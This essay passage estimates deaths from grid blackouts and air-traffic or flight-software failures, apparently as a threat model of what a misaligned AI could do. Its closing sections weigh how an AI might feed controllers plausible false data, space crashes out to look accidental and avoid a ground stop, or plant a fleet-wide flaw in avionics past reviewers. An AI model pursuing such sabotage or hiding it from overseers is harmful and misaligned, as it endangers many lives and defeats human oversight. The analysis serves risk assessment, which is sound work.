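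Cold and heat usually take time to become dangerous, because buildings cool down or heat up gradually. Dialysis patients typically need treatment about three times a week, so the danger to them grows over several days. Unsafe water takes even longer to make people ill. *New Report Details Impact of Winter Storm Uri on Texans* (Stipes) reports that almost half of Texas residents lost running water, for more than two days on average. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel and repairs. A month after Hurricane Maria in 2017, only 9 of Puerto Rico's 68 hospitals had their power back.

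Among the frailest people, most deaths from an outage seem to come early. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compared Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma in 2017 with homes that kept it. Mortality in the homes that lost power was roughly 25 percent higher over the first 7 days and about 10 percent higher over the first 30. The 30-day figure includes the first week, so more than half of the extra deaths probably happened in that week. Because all the homes went through the same hurricane, the study separates the effect of the outage from that of the weather better than most comparisons do, although the homes that lost power may have been where the wind was strongest. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* made a similar comparison in Texas, where 231 of 1,174 homes reported losing power or water, and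 found slightly higher mortality in those homes.

### New York in summer, Texas in winter

New York's blackout began at about 16:10 on 14 August 2003, when the temperature was above 32°C. Power returned to some neighbourhoods by early the next morning and to the whole city by the evening of the 15th. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths during the blackout with the number predicted by a statistical model of the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, which allowed for weather, season and long-term trends.

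Deaths rose by 28 percent, or about 90 people. The official count was six, according to Simply Statistics' *The power of power* (2012). Accidental deaths rose by 122 percent (margin of error 28 to 287 percent), and deaths from disease rose by 25 percent (12 to 41 percent). Disease causes many more deaths than accidents do, so its smaller percentage increase accounts for most of the 90 additional deaths.

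These deaths occurred in a city of about eight million people, so dividing them by the 50 million who lost power across the region would understate the death rate by a factor of about six.

A blackout may also kill people who would have died within days anyway, in which case deaths should drop below normal soon afterwards. Anderson and Bell found instead that mortality stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, so the blackout apparently shortened lives by more than a few days. But the study covers only one blackout, in hot weather. It adjusted for the usual effect of heat on deaths, but that doesn't show how many of the 90 people would have survived the same blackout in October, when losing air conditioning would hardly have mattered.

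The final official toll in Texas was 246, of which the state classed 148 deaths as direct, 92 as indirect and six as possible (Svitek, 2022). The state health department included a death only if a medical certifier verified its link with the storm (Texas DSHS, 2021). That rule keeps out unrelated deaths, but it also misses deaths caused by the storm that nobody connected with it.

BuzzFeed journalists estimated excess deaths instead. Their best estimate was 702 in the week ending 20 February alone, with a range from 426 to 978, according to KUT's *Texas Winter Storm Death Toll Could Be Much Higher* (2021). That is between four and five times the official count at the time and almost three times the final count.

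BuzzFeed also found no rise in deaths in neighbouring states that had the storm but no widespread power cuts. This is fairly good evidence that the loss of power caused most of the extra deaths, but it is not conclusive, because the cold was not equally severe everywhere and many Texans also had no running water. Covid-19 was also killing many people that winter, which makes the expected number of deaths less certain than in an ordinary year.

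### Ten hours in Spain, months in Puerto Rico

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 is the best test of how deadly a short blackout is in mild weather. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates how many people would have died without the blackout, using daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 in 22 regions with about 55 million inhabitants. Konstantinoudis and Riou built three models that allowed for temperature, public holidays and Covid-19, and used the one that best reproduced past deaths.

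In Spain, about 167 more people died than expected (range 28 to 300) on the day of the blackout and the two days after it. Only about 14 of the extra deaths occurred on the day itself. Women aged 85 or over accounted for 98 of the 167, which may mean that the blackout disrupted care homes and home nursing most. Portugal had no clear increase in deaths.

Spain's mortality monitoring system gave a similar but less certain estimate. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 extra deaths over three days, an increase of 4.2 percent, with a range from 35 fewer deaths than normal to 330 more. Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated 167 extra deaths but describe this as a rise of only 2.4 percent. The two percentages are hard to reconcile, because the monitoring figures imply about 3,500 expected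 deaths in three days, and 167 would be nearly 5 percent of that.

By the end of the week, excess deaths in Spain had fallen to 72, with a range that extended well below zero. Konstantinoudis and Riou think some very frail people may have died a few days early, and that the later days, when everybody had power again, added noise. If the first explanation is right, the Spanish blackout differed from the one in New York, where no dip in deaths followed.

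Findings from other blackouts vary too. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite rises in mortality of 2 to 6 percent in the days after smaller power cuts in New York between 2002 and 2014, and of 11 percent in Tokyo after a typhoon in 2019. But *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of the Tokyo area, found that power cuts had little effect on mortality.

Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's power grid on 20 September 2017, and crews needed more than 200 days to restore electricity to most residents, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. About half of the residents also lost water and sanitation. The first official death toll was 64. The government later raised it to 2,975 after commissioning a study, and a Harvard survey suggested that as many as 4,645 people might have died, according to *Hurricane María and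 Public Health in Puerto Rico*. *Many old people taking care of old people* cites a lower estimate of 1,205 deaths, including 1,038 among people aged 60 or over.

The estimates differ partly because so many people left the island, which lowers the number of deaths expected there. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* describes a review of the competing methods. The review accounted for these departures and estimated 3,000 to 3,500 deaths by early spring 2018, close to the government's figure.

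None of these totals counts only deaths caused by the power cut. They include people killed by the hurricane's wind, floods and landslides, and people who could not reach a doctor because the road was blocked or the phones were dead. The totals would also have been higher without a good deal of outside help. Some dialysis centres, for instance, brought in generators, medical supplies and water filters from the mainland.

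### A week without power for 100 million people

The simplest estimate assumes that deaths rise by 28 percent, as they did in New York. At about 9 deaths per 1,000 people a year, roughly the American rate, a population of 100 million has about 17,000 deaths in an ordinary week, so the increase would add about 4,800.

This is probably too low, because the increase is averaged over two calendar days, while most of the city was dark for only about one, as Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage* notes. Ninety deaths over 8 million person-days is about 11 per million person-days. At that rate, the scenario's 700 million person-days would result in about 8,000 deaths.

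A survey in the University of Houston's *Winter Storm 2021 and the Lifting of COVID-19 Restrictions in Texas* covered counties that hold 91.5 percent of the state's population of about 29 million. It found that 69 percent of people there lost power, for an average of 42 hours. That is some 18 million people and a total of 32 million person-days without power, so BuzzFeed's 702 deaths come to 22 per million person-days. The normal death rate is about the same, so a day without power in that cold roughly doubled a person's risk of dying.

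| Blackout | Extra deaths | Person-days without power | Deaths per million person-days | Same rate for 100 million people over a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 167 | 19 million | 9 | 6,000 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 2,975 | 300 million | 10 | 7,000 |
| New York, 2003 | 90 | 8 million | 11 | 8,000 |
| Texas, 2021 | 702 | 32 million | 22 | 15,000 |

The Spanish row is based on the assumption that 45 million people on the mainland had no power for ten hours. For the Puerto Rican row, the assumption is that three million people waited 100 days on average. The 100 days is a guess based on the 200 days that crews needed to reach most of them. If the average wait was longer, the death rate was lower than the row shows.

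The rows agree more closely than their data justify. Statistical error alone gives a range of 1,000 to 11,000 deaths for the Spanish result and 9,000 to 21,000 for the Texan one. The number of people without power is also uncertain. *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand* gives roughly 12 million Texans, which, combined with the same 42 hours, raises the estimate for 100 million people to about 23,000 deaths.

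Assuming that the rate stays constant all week is a bigger leap. It could fall after a day or two, if deaths from generators, stairs and stopped ventilators come mostly at the start, or rise as supplies run out. Help would also be scarcer than in Puerto Rico, where three million people were in trouble and more than 300 million other Americans could send supplies. A blackout affecting 100 million Americans would leave only about two helpers for each person without power. If the Texan rate held for three days and then doubled for the remaining four, about 24,000 people would die, which is the same order of magnitude as with a constant rate.

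A week-long blackout of this size would kill a million people only if the death rate were about 65 times the rate in Texas. No recorded blackout has had a death rate anywhere near that high, but a model of a blackout has produced one.

### What if it happens in a heatwave?

*How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone, Gronlund and colleagues, 2023) simulates citywide blackouts during real five-day heatwaves in Atlanta (1995), Detroit (1994) and Phoenix (2006). Each city has no power for 48 hours, and then supply returns district by district over the next 72 hours.

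The researchers modelled the temperature in each neighbourhood and inside each type of home. They then placed a simulated population in those homes and worked out how hot each person would be. They used this to estimate the risk of death.

| City | Deaths with power | Deaths without power | Extra deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Detroit | 107 | 221 | 16 |
| Phoenix | 19 | 13,250 | 915 |

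In Phoenix, where the heatwave peaked at 45°C and nights cooled only to about 32°C, almost 1 percent of the population would die. The paper describes the increase in deaths there as about 700 percent, but its figures imply a 700-fold increase. Nearly all homes in Phoenix have central air conditioning, compared with just over half in Detroit, so Phoenix is safer than Detroit in an ordinary heatwave but far more dangerous in a blackout.

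The last step of the calculation is the weakest. Studies of heat and mortality relate deaths to the outdoor temperature at a weather station, and no equivalent exists for the temperature people experience indoors. Stone and colleagues therefore converted the heat people experience into the outdoor temperature that would normally accompany it, and used the risk of death at that temperature. In an air-conditioned city, indoor temperature hardly changes as the day gets hotter, so a rise of 6 degrees indoors, about the model's average for Phoenix, converts to a very large rise outdoors.

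A city of 1.4 million people normally has around 160 deaths in five days, so 13,250 is about 80 times the usual number. The risk curve for Phoenix rises by about 5.5 percent per degree Celsius. If that rate compounds, an 80-fold increase would take about 80 degrees of additional outdoor heat. The modeled figure appears to depend on extending the curve far beyond any temperature at which researchers have measured deaths.

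The model also assumes that everyone stays at home for the whole five days. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that in reality people would drive to cooler places, and the authorities would evacuate some of the most vulnerable and open cooling centres with generators. But the model could also underestimate deaths, because it assumes that hospitals can treat everybody. It predicts more than 800,000 emergency visits in Phoenix, where emergency departments have fewer than 3,000 beds, so many people who would normally survive heatstroke might not.

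Stone and colleagues defend the Phoenix figure by pointing to people who already live there without air conditioning. In 2021, officials recorded 130 heat deaths among about 8,200 homeless people in the Phoenix area, or 1.6 percent. That rate is higher than the model's, but it covers a whole summer instead of five days, and homeless people differ from the general population in health and in how used they are to heat. The comparison makes deaths on this scale conceivable but does not confirm the number.

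Even if the Phoenix figure is ten times too high, the blackout would kill more than 1,300 people in one city, and the rate per person-day would be more than ten times the Texan one. The estimate of 5,000 to 20,000 is therefore most likely to be wrong when it is hot. But the effect depends on how many of the people without power live in a desert. If the 100 million people without power include the roughly five million in greater Phoenix, and the death rate is the model's full rate there and Detroit's rate everywhere else, the total is about 61,000 deaths. With the Phoenix rate cut to a tenth, it is about 20,000.

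An attacker could wait for a heatwave, when the grid is under strain, but could not easily make one cover a whole region at Phoenix temperatures. In very hot countries where few homes have air conditioning, a blackout would also raise indoor temperatures less, although it would still stop fans and water pumps.

### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

People discussing blackouts often cite a much larger estimate, that losing the national grid for a year could kill up to 90 percent of Americans. The claim grew out of concern about electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the atmosphere, which could damage electronics and transformers over a very wide area. People often attribute the figure to the EMP Commission, which Congress set up to study the danger.

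The best-known source is an exchange at a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 10 July 2008. Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman from Maryland, described William Forstchen's forthcoming novel *One Second After*, in which an EMP attack leaves 90 percent of the population dead within a year. He asked William Graham, the EMP commission's chairman, whether that was realistic, and Graham said it was in the correct range. Graham reasoned that the country had no experience of such a loss, and that a rural economy could perhaps support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population.

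Others then repeated the number. In 2015 James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told a Senate committee that there were two estimates of the deaths from a long outage, and Power Magazine's *Expert* put the higher one in its headline. The National Interest's *The Threat of EMP Attack is Very Real* attributes the figure to the commission's reports and says people would die of mass starvation and disease after food distribution collapsed.

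People close to the commission have also given much lower numbers. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes testimony from Lowell Wood, a physicist who served on the commission, that a year without power would kill "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more". The Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns ‘blackout’ of electricity, food, water*, an article about a commission report, refers to "millions" of likely deaths. Estimates for similar scenarios run from millions to about 300 million, which suggests that nobody had worked out the toll in detail.

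*An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019) reviewed the congressional testimony, official reports and scientific papers and found no published model behind the 90 percent figure. It also could not confirm a primary source for the figure. These findings are more convincing because the review is sympathetic to the commission's warnings and critical of the power industry's reassurances.

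Researchers also disagree about how much of the American grid a single high-altitude explosion would disable. A 2010 study calculated that it would bring down the entire grid, while a 2017 study from a research institute funded by the power industry concluded that it would damage only a few scattered transformers. The review calls these results incompatible and notes that readers tend to believe whichever institution they already trust. Physics Today's *Conservative media sustain alarm about a possible electromagnetic pulse catastrophe* describes how opinion writers kept the alarm going in the meantime.

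The scenario begins with an exploding warhead, which an AI without weapons would not have. An attack through grid software would also leave most lorries, tractors and radios working.

### Food, repair and outside help

Graham's argument assumes that a country without electricity can feed only as many people as it did before electrification. Wood similarly compared the result to the 1880s. But the United States had about 50 million people in 1880 and exported grain, so 30 million is a low figure even for a rural economy. The argument also assumes that hardly anyone leaves, repairs anything or receives food from abroad for a year.

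Research on farming without industry suggests a serious but smaller loss of food. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues modelled how harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would change if electrical infrastructure failed worldwide. In the model, yields fell by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, while farmers rationed their stocks of fuel and fertiliser, and by 35 to 48 percent once those ran out. In some regions, including parts of North America, the loss could reach 75 percent.

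Losses that large would cause famine in many countries. But the United States turns a large share of its maize into animal feed and motor fuel, and people could eat much of it instead. Getting the food to them would be harder than growing it, because fuel pumps, cold stores, grain mills and payment systems all need electricity. If a government failed to keep some of these running, a very large number of people could die while there was still grain in the silos. That number is hard to estimate, and it can't be calculated from a yield model.

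Actual long outages have killed a far smaller share of the population than the claimed 90 percent. After Hurricane Maria, some residents of Puerto Rico had no power for more than half a year, and the hurricane and outage together killed about 0.1 percent of the population. A 90 percent death rate would be 900 times higher.

Ukraine has endured power outages over a longer period. Russia has attacked its power stations and substations repeatedly since October 2022, and on 23 November that year most of the country lost power. Millions of people have since had electricity for only part of the day during winter. Crews kept repairing the grid, neighbouring countries supplied electricity, and donors sent transformers and generators. Local authorities opened heated shelters where people could charge their phones. The outages surely killed people, but those deaths are very hard to separate from the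 other effects of the war, particularly because millions of Ukrainians had fled.

Both places had outside help, which a country the size of the United States could not count on to the same degree. Most Ukrainian outages were also partial or rotating, which made them less dangerous than a continuous blackout. So these cases cannot rule out mass starvation in a total blackout that nobody repairs. They show that people start repairing a grid at once, even under missile fire, and that a little electricity sent where it is most needed keeps many people alive.

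Starvation is also too slow to add many deaths in the first month. Most adults can survive for weeks on very little food, and homes, shops and warehouses already have some in stock when the power fails. Water is more urgent, because a city can run out within days once its pumps stop.

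## What happens to aircraft when the systems they depend on fail?

Losing air traffic control has not so far killed very large numbers of people, even though several hundred thousand are in the air over the United States on a busy afternoon and an airliner, unlike a train, cannot stop when something goes wrong. On 13 November 2026, radar and radio became unreliable across most of the country with about 3,500 aircraft in the air, and all of them landed safely. Faulty software and false data have brought down airliners, but only one or two at a time. An attack through the ground systems would most likely kill nobody, and at worst perhaps a few hundred people. Killing thousands would probably require a hidden flaw in the aircraft themselves.

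### How aircraft stay apart

American air traffic control is split among several types of facility, according to a Hindustan Times account of the November failure. Tower controllers handle aircraft on and near the runways. Approach facilities guide them between the airport and cruising altitude, where regional en route centres take over. A national command centre can order a *ground stop*, which keeps aircraft from departing but lets those in the air continue and land.

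An en route centre's computers combine data from up to 64 radars with the GPS positions that aircraft broadcast. Controllers speak to pilots through remote transmitters, connected to the centre by telecoms lines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, built a separate set of backup radios after a damaged telephone cable silenced 22 of one centre's channels for four hours in 1967. If radar becomes unreliable, controllers can use older methods, such as putting aircraft at different altitudes or using the positions that pilots report to space them by time and distance.

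Pilots also have rules for losing radio contact. Under the FAA's *Section 4. Two‐way Radio Communications Failure*, a crew flying in cloud continues along the route that controllers last assigned, and a crew in clear weather remains in clear weather and lands as soon as practicable. Controllers can therefore predict where an aircraft will go when they can't reach its crew.

| Layer | What it does | Does it work without the ground network? |
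|---|---|---|
| Controllers with radar | See conflicts early and direct aircraft around them | No |
| Radio | Carries instructions and position reports | Partly, because pilots can still talk to each other and often to a tower |
| Spacing by altitude and time | Keeps aircraft apart without radar | Partly, because it needs some voice contact |
| Rules for lost contact | Keep silent aircraft predictable | Yes |
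| Onboard collision warning | Instructs pilots to climb or descend | Yes |
| The crew's own eyes | Spot nearby aircraft | Yes, in clear weather |

The onboard warning comes from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), described in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (Suchy, 2024). Once a second, TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, radio devices that reply with their altitude. It works out the distance from the reply and divides it by the closing speed to get the time left until the closest approach. Two jets 10 nautical miles apart with a closing speed of 900 knots have 40 seconds. TCAS first warns pilots to look for the other aircraft, 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. If the danger continues, an instruction to climb or descend follows 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and pilots should react within five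 seconds. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that their instructions do not conflict.

FAA safety studies found that the collision-avoidance system TCAS cuts near-collisions by more than 90%. But it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it depends on accurate altitude reports and on pilots following its instructions. It also gives no instructions to climb or descend when the aircraft is close to the ground. That limit mattered in January 2025, when a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

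### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The failure began with routine maintenance at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecoms network, was replacing a copper connection with fibre because the telephone company was about to discontinue it. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a preliminary account on 1 December, reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. He said a technician had tried to install a new router on 21 October and given up. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line was preventing the router from configuring itself properly. He eventually forced the installation through, and the router flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line.

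A router that L3Harris had installed three weeks earlier at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, also began sending connection attempts. The network received about 1,000 of them every four to five seconds, and its older equipment became unstable, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. From about 3:36 pm Eastern time, radar and radio signals cut in and out at 17 of the 22 en route centres. The fault affected both primary and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (2026).

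The FAA ordered the ground stop at 3:54 pm, 18 minutes after the trouble started, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). Controllers guided aircraft down using the frequencies and radar feeds that still worked. By 7:05 pm, 670 flights had turned back and another 157 had diverted. L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking traffic from the two sites, and the FAA lifted the order at 8:15 pm.

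Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at a briefing that evening that fewer than 400 aircraft were still in the air, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Nationwide FAA Ground Stop After Telecom Outage*. Novak and McKay's *Nationwide FAA Ground Stop Is Over, Sean Duffy Says* gives the time of the briefing as 8:30 pm. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all because of the ground stop.

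The companies involved still disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, Duffy told senators on 2 December that the new router was sound and the contractor had made the error, though he admitted that the FAA should have supervised the work better. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Cisco, which made the older routers, also blamed L3Harris. Cisco wrote that L3Harris had enabled a broadcasting feature on routers at the edge of the network, when it belongs at the centre, and had been slow to detect the instability. The maker of the new router said it had worked as configured.

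A technician's faulty installation of one router at a remote site disrupted radar and radio across most of the country. The FAA had installed the same kind of router at least 68 times without trouble, but a router upgrade in November 2009 had caused a similar, smaller failure. FAA chief Bedford told Congress that the safeguards adopted after the 2009 failure had not been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. Officials found no sign of a cyberattack, but an attacker might be able to close American airspace for an evening by doing little more than the technician did by accident.

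However, closing the airspace is very different from causing a crash. The outage was also only partial, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen if every radar and radio failed for hours.

### Newark in 2025 and the flight notices in 2023

On 28 April and 9 May 2025, the controllers in Philadelphia who direct traffic around Newark airport lost both radar and radio for up to 90 seconds. The main data line had failed and the backup did not take over immediately. An aircraft flying at 200 knots covers five nautical miles in 90 seconds, and controllers near an airport typically keep aircraft only three miles apart.

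ABC News' *This redundant aviation safety net helps keep planes safe when controllers lose contact* explains why nothing worse happened. Voice contact returned first, and controllers handed aircraft over to colleagues elsewhere while the radar restarted. They could also have used emergency frequencies, text messages to the cockpit and signal lamps in the tower, but didn't need to. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator, judged that the risk of a collision had risen, but not significantly. The outages affected the controllers more than the aircraft. Between five and seven controllers went on trauma leave, and the FAA limited Newark to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour, down from 38 or 39 of each.

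The failure of 11 January 2023 was less dangerous. Contract staff accidentally deleted files while working on the database for the system that sends pilots safety notices, such as warnings of closed runways. The FAA stopped departures nationwide for about an hour and a half. Radar and radio kept working, and crews already in the air had received their notices before take-off.

After that outage, the FAA reviewed all 138 of its air traffic control systems and found 51 unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable. More failures are therefore likely, with or without an attacker. On 21 September 2026, flights into New York, Philadelphia, Boston and Washington stopped for eight hours after both data links to the Philadelphia facility failed. A construction crew had accidentally cut the backup link.

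### Can software bring an aircraft down?

Regulators in the United States and Europe accept a standard called DO-178C for flight software. It sets five levels based on the worst effect a failure could have. At the top level, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, developers must trace the code to written requirements and test each condition that can change a decision. The equipment as a whole must meet a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

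Manufacturers also separate critical systems from the rest. Flight controls have little or no connection to the cabin's wi-fi and entertainment systems, and any links restrict what data can pass between them. Critical functions run on several computers, which on some aircraft use different hardware and programs so that one mistake is less likely to disable them all. Airline engineers install updates on the ground and check the version, and many newer aircraft reject software without a valid digital signature.

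These precautions work best against code that departs from its specification. They protect less well when the specification itself is wrong, as it was on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashes of that aircraft killed 346 people: Lion Air Flight 610 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, which killed 189, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, which killed 157.

Both aircraft had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing appeared to meet the air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to correct the problem within seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test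 pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The day before the Lion Air crash, however, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and landed safely.

Regulators did not ground the 737 MAX worldwide until after its second crash, 132 days after the first. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on one. After the second, the worldwide grounding took about three days.

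On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without any command from its pilots, injuring several people. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent version of its software, although some radiation specialists doubted that the Sun had been active enough that day. On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. Most only had to return to the previous software version, which took a few hours. By 1 December, fewer than 100 still needed the fix.

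Nobody died, and the fix was unusually quick. But an approved update had put the same weakness into thousands of aircraft, much as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had disabled millions of office computers in July 2024. The Airbus flaw needed a rare event to trigger it, so it was unlikely to affect many aircraft on the same day. A flaw planted deliberately might be triggered in many aircraft at once.

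### False positions from the sky

Interference with satellite navigation now happens every day, so it shows how crews cope with bad data. *Jamming* drowns out the satellite signal, while *spoofing* replaces it with a false one that makes the receiver calculate the wrong position. The airlines' trade association, IATA, recorded 57.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, about twice the 2021 rate of 28.1 (*Safety Risk Assessment GNSS Interference*, 2026). Between 2023 and 2025, reports of jamming rose by 67 percent and reports of spoofing by 193 percent, according to Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*.

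There were 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to IATA (2026). If GPS losses occurred at the same rate on all of them, there were about 2.2 million that year. Eight accidents from all causes were fatal, with 394 deaths on board, according to Aviacionaldia's *2025 IATA annual safety report* (2026). An Air India crash and the collision near Washington accounted for more than 77 percent of those deaths, and investigators have not linked either to interference.

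Airliners cope well with the loss of satellite navigation because they also have inertial systems, which track the aircraft's own movement, and can use radio beacons on the ground. In November 2026, suspected jamming affected about 50 aircraft over the Netherlands for some 20 minutes. Seven of them were due to land at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, and all landed safely, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Latvia recorded 1,276 cases of GPS interference in 2025, up from 26 in 2022. It recorded another 848 in the first ten months of 2026, 27.7 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026).

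GPS interference weakens more than one safeguard. Aircraft broadcast their GPS positions to controllers, so a false position can mislead both pilots and controllers, leaving radar as the main independent check. Interference also affects the system that warns pilots about high ground, and a crew that has heard many false alarms may react too slowly to a real one. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) counts 36,253 reports of interference between January 2023 and September 2024, and 8,896 reports involving ground warnings.

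*Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published in November 2026 by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, concludes that the FAA still has work to do against such attacks. An AI without equipment of its own would also have to take over somebody else's transmitter, and the signal would reach only the aircraft within range.

### How many people are in the air?

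The most people who could die in aircraft at one moment is the number of aircraft in flight multiplied by the number of people in each. On 13 November 2026, about 11,000 flights with more than 1.5 million passengers were due to leave US airports after 4 pm, or about 136 passengers per flight. With 3,500 aircraft in the air, that gives:

3,500 × 136 ≈ 476,000 people

This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because some of the 3,500 were cargo or private aircraft. Worldwide, there are 38.7 million flights a year. If they last two and a half hours on average, about 11,000 aircraft are in the air at a typical moment. With the same number of passengers per aircraft, they would carry about 1.5 million people.

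Even 1 percent of the US figure would mean losing 35 airliners and about 4,800 people in one afternoon. Over the five years to 2025, the whole world averaged six fatal accidents and 198 deaths on board a year. To reach that 1 percent through the ground systems, an attacker would need nearly all of the following to happen:

- Radar and radio fail, or show a false picture, at many facilities at once.
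- Controllers cannot use backup radios, emergency frequencies or neighbouring facilities, or see no reason to.
- Pilots leave their last assigned routes and altitudes, or follow false instructions that put them in danger.
- TCAS fails on dozens of aircraft, or their crews ignore it.
- The same crews do not see each other in time.

Aircraft are also small compared with the sky, which makes it hard to cause collisions just by taking the controllers away. Suppose that all 3,500 aircraft were spread evenly over the 8 million square kilometres of the mainland United States and across 20 altitudes, with 175 at each. Every one flies at its exact altitude, and nobody tries to avoid anybody else. Two jets with a wingspan of 36 metres collide if their centres pass within 36 metres, so each sweeps a path 72 metres wide. At a relative speed of 800 kilometres an hour, the expected number is:

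collisions per hour = ½ × 3,500 × (175 ÷ 8,000,000) × 0.072 × 800 ≈ 2.2

This rate falls quickly as aircraft land, because half as many aircraft have only a quarter as many collisions. If they landed as fast as they did in November 2026, there would be between two and three collisions in total. But traffic bunches together on busy routes and near airports. If that made collisions ten times as likely, there would be about 23, killing some 6,300 people, or a little over 1 percent of those in the air. If TCAS worked as well as the FAA estimates, it would reduce this to about two collisions and 600 deaths. The calculation ignores pilots' ability to see and avoid other aircraft and the altitudes that controllers had already assigned, both of which would prevent some collisions. But it also leaves out collisions on runways, and TCAS helps least near airports, where the bunching is worst.

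A ground stop limits the number of aircraft at risk by preventing takeoffs, and those already flying have only hours of fuel. On 11 September 2001, the FAA also ordered aircraft in the air to land at the nearest suitable airport, and controllers landed about 4,500 in roughly two and a half hours. Their radar and radio were working that day, so landing aircraft after a cyberattack that disabled these systems would probably take longer. Aircraft on long ocean flights would remain at risk the longest.

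Grounding aircraft puts some travellers on the road, but this adds few deaths. If a tenth of the 1.5 million passengers had instead driven 800 kilometres, two to a car, the expected toll would be less than one death at the normal American rate of road deaths.

### What if the data is false but looks right?

These cases are less reassuring about a misaligned AI, because equipment that fails by accident usually fails in a way that people notice. In November 2026 controllers saw inconsistent data and stopped departures within minutes. A misaligned AI could instead supply false data that looked normal, and the controllers would have no reason to stop anything.

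Errors that seemed plausible to crews have killed people. In 1979 Air New Zealand staff changed the coordinates in the flight plan for a sightseeing trip to Antarctica without telling the crew. The pilots believed they were flying over open water and sea ice, and hit Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. In 2002 a controller in Zurich told a Russian crew to descend just before the aircraft's collision avoidance system, TCAS, instructed them to climb. The pilots obeyed the controller, while the crew of a cargo jet obeyed their own TCAS and also descended. The two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, and 71 people died. That night the controller was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled his main telephone line and part of his collision warning system. Pilots now have a clear rule to follow TCAS over a controller when the two conflict.

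The false sensor readings on the 737 MAX belong with these cases because MCAS had no second reading to compare them with. Each of the three errors destroyed at most two aircraft, but nobody was trying to kill anyone, so the death tolls are not an upper limit on how many people deliberate deception could kill.

Causing many collisions this way would still be difficult. A false radar picture would have to agree with the pilots' position reports and with what controllers in neighbouring centres could see. TCAS would still measure the distance between aircraft directly, whatever the controllers' screens showed. Two jets also have to pass within metres of each other to collide, so most wrong instructions would cause a near miss, which crews report. An AI tool that advised controllers could mislead them more easily than an outsider could, but it would face the same obstacles.

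If the AI caused dozens of crashes in an afternoon, the FAA would almost certainly ground all flights. The AI could stay hidden for longer by causing one crash every few months and making each look like an accident. The 737 MAX, for example, kept flying for more than four months after its first crash. But this approach would kill hundreds of people over a year, and far fewer in the hours to weeks that matter here.

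A hidden flaw in the aircraft could avoid this trade-off, because it could affect a whole fleet at once, too suddenly for a ground stop to help anyone already in the air. If a third of the 6,000 aircraft in the Airbus recall were flying with 150 people in each, 300,000 people would be exposed. A flaw that crashed one in a hundred of those planes would kill about 3,000 people. To plant it, the AI would have to change the software at the manufacturer or a supplier, get the change past reviewers and tests, and defeat any backup computers that ran different programs. No publicly known attack has put malicious code into an airliner's flight controls. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is limited evidence of how well reviewers, who mostly look for honest mistakes, would do against a capable AI that was trying to deceive them.

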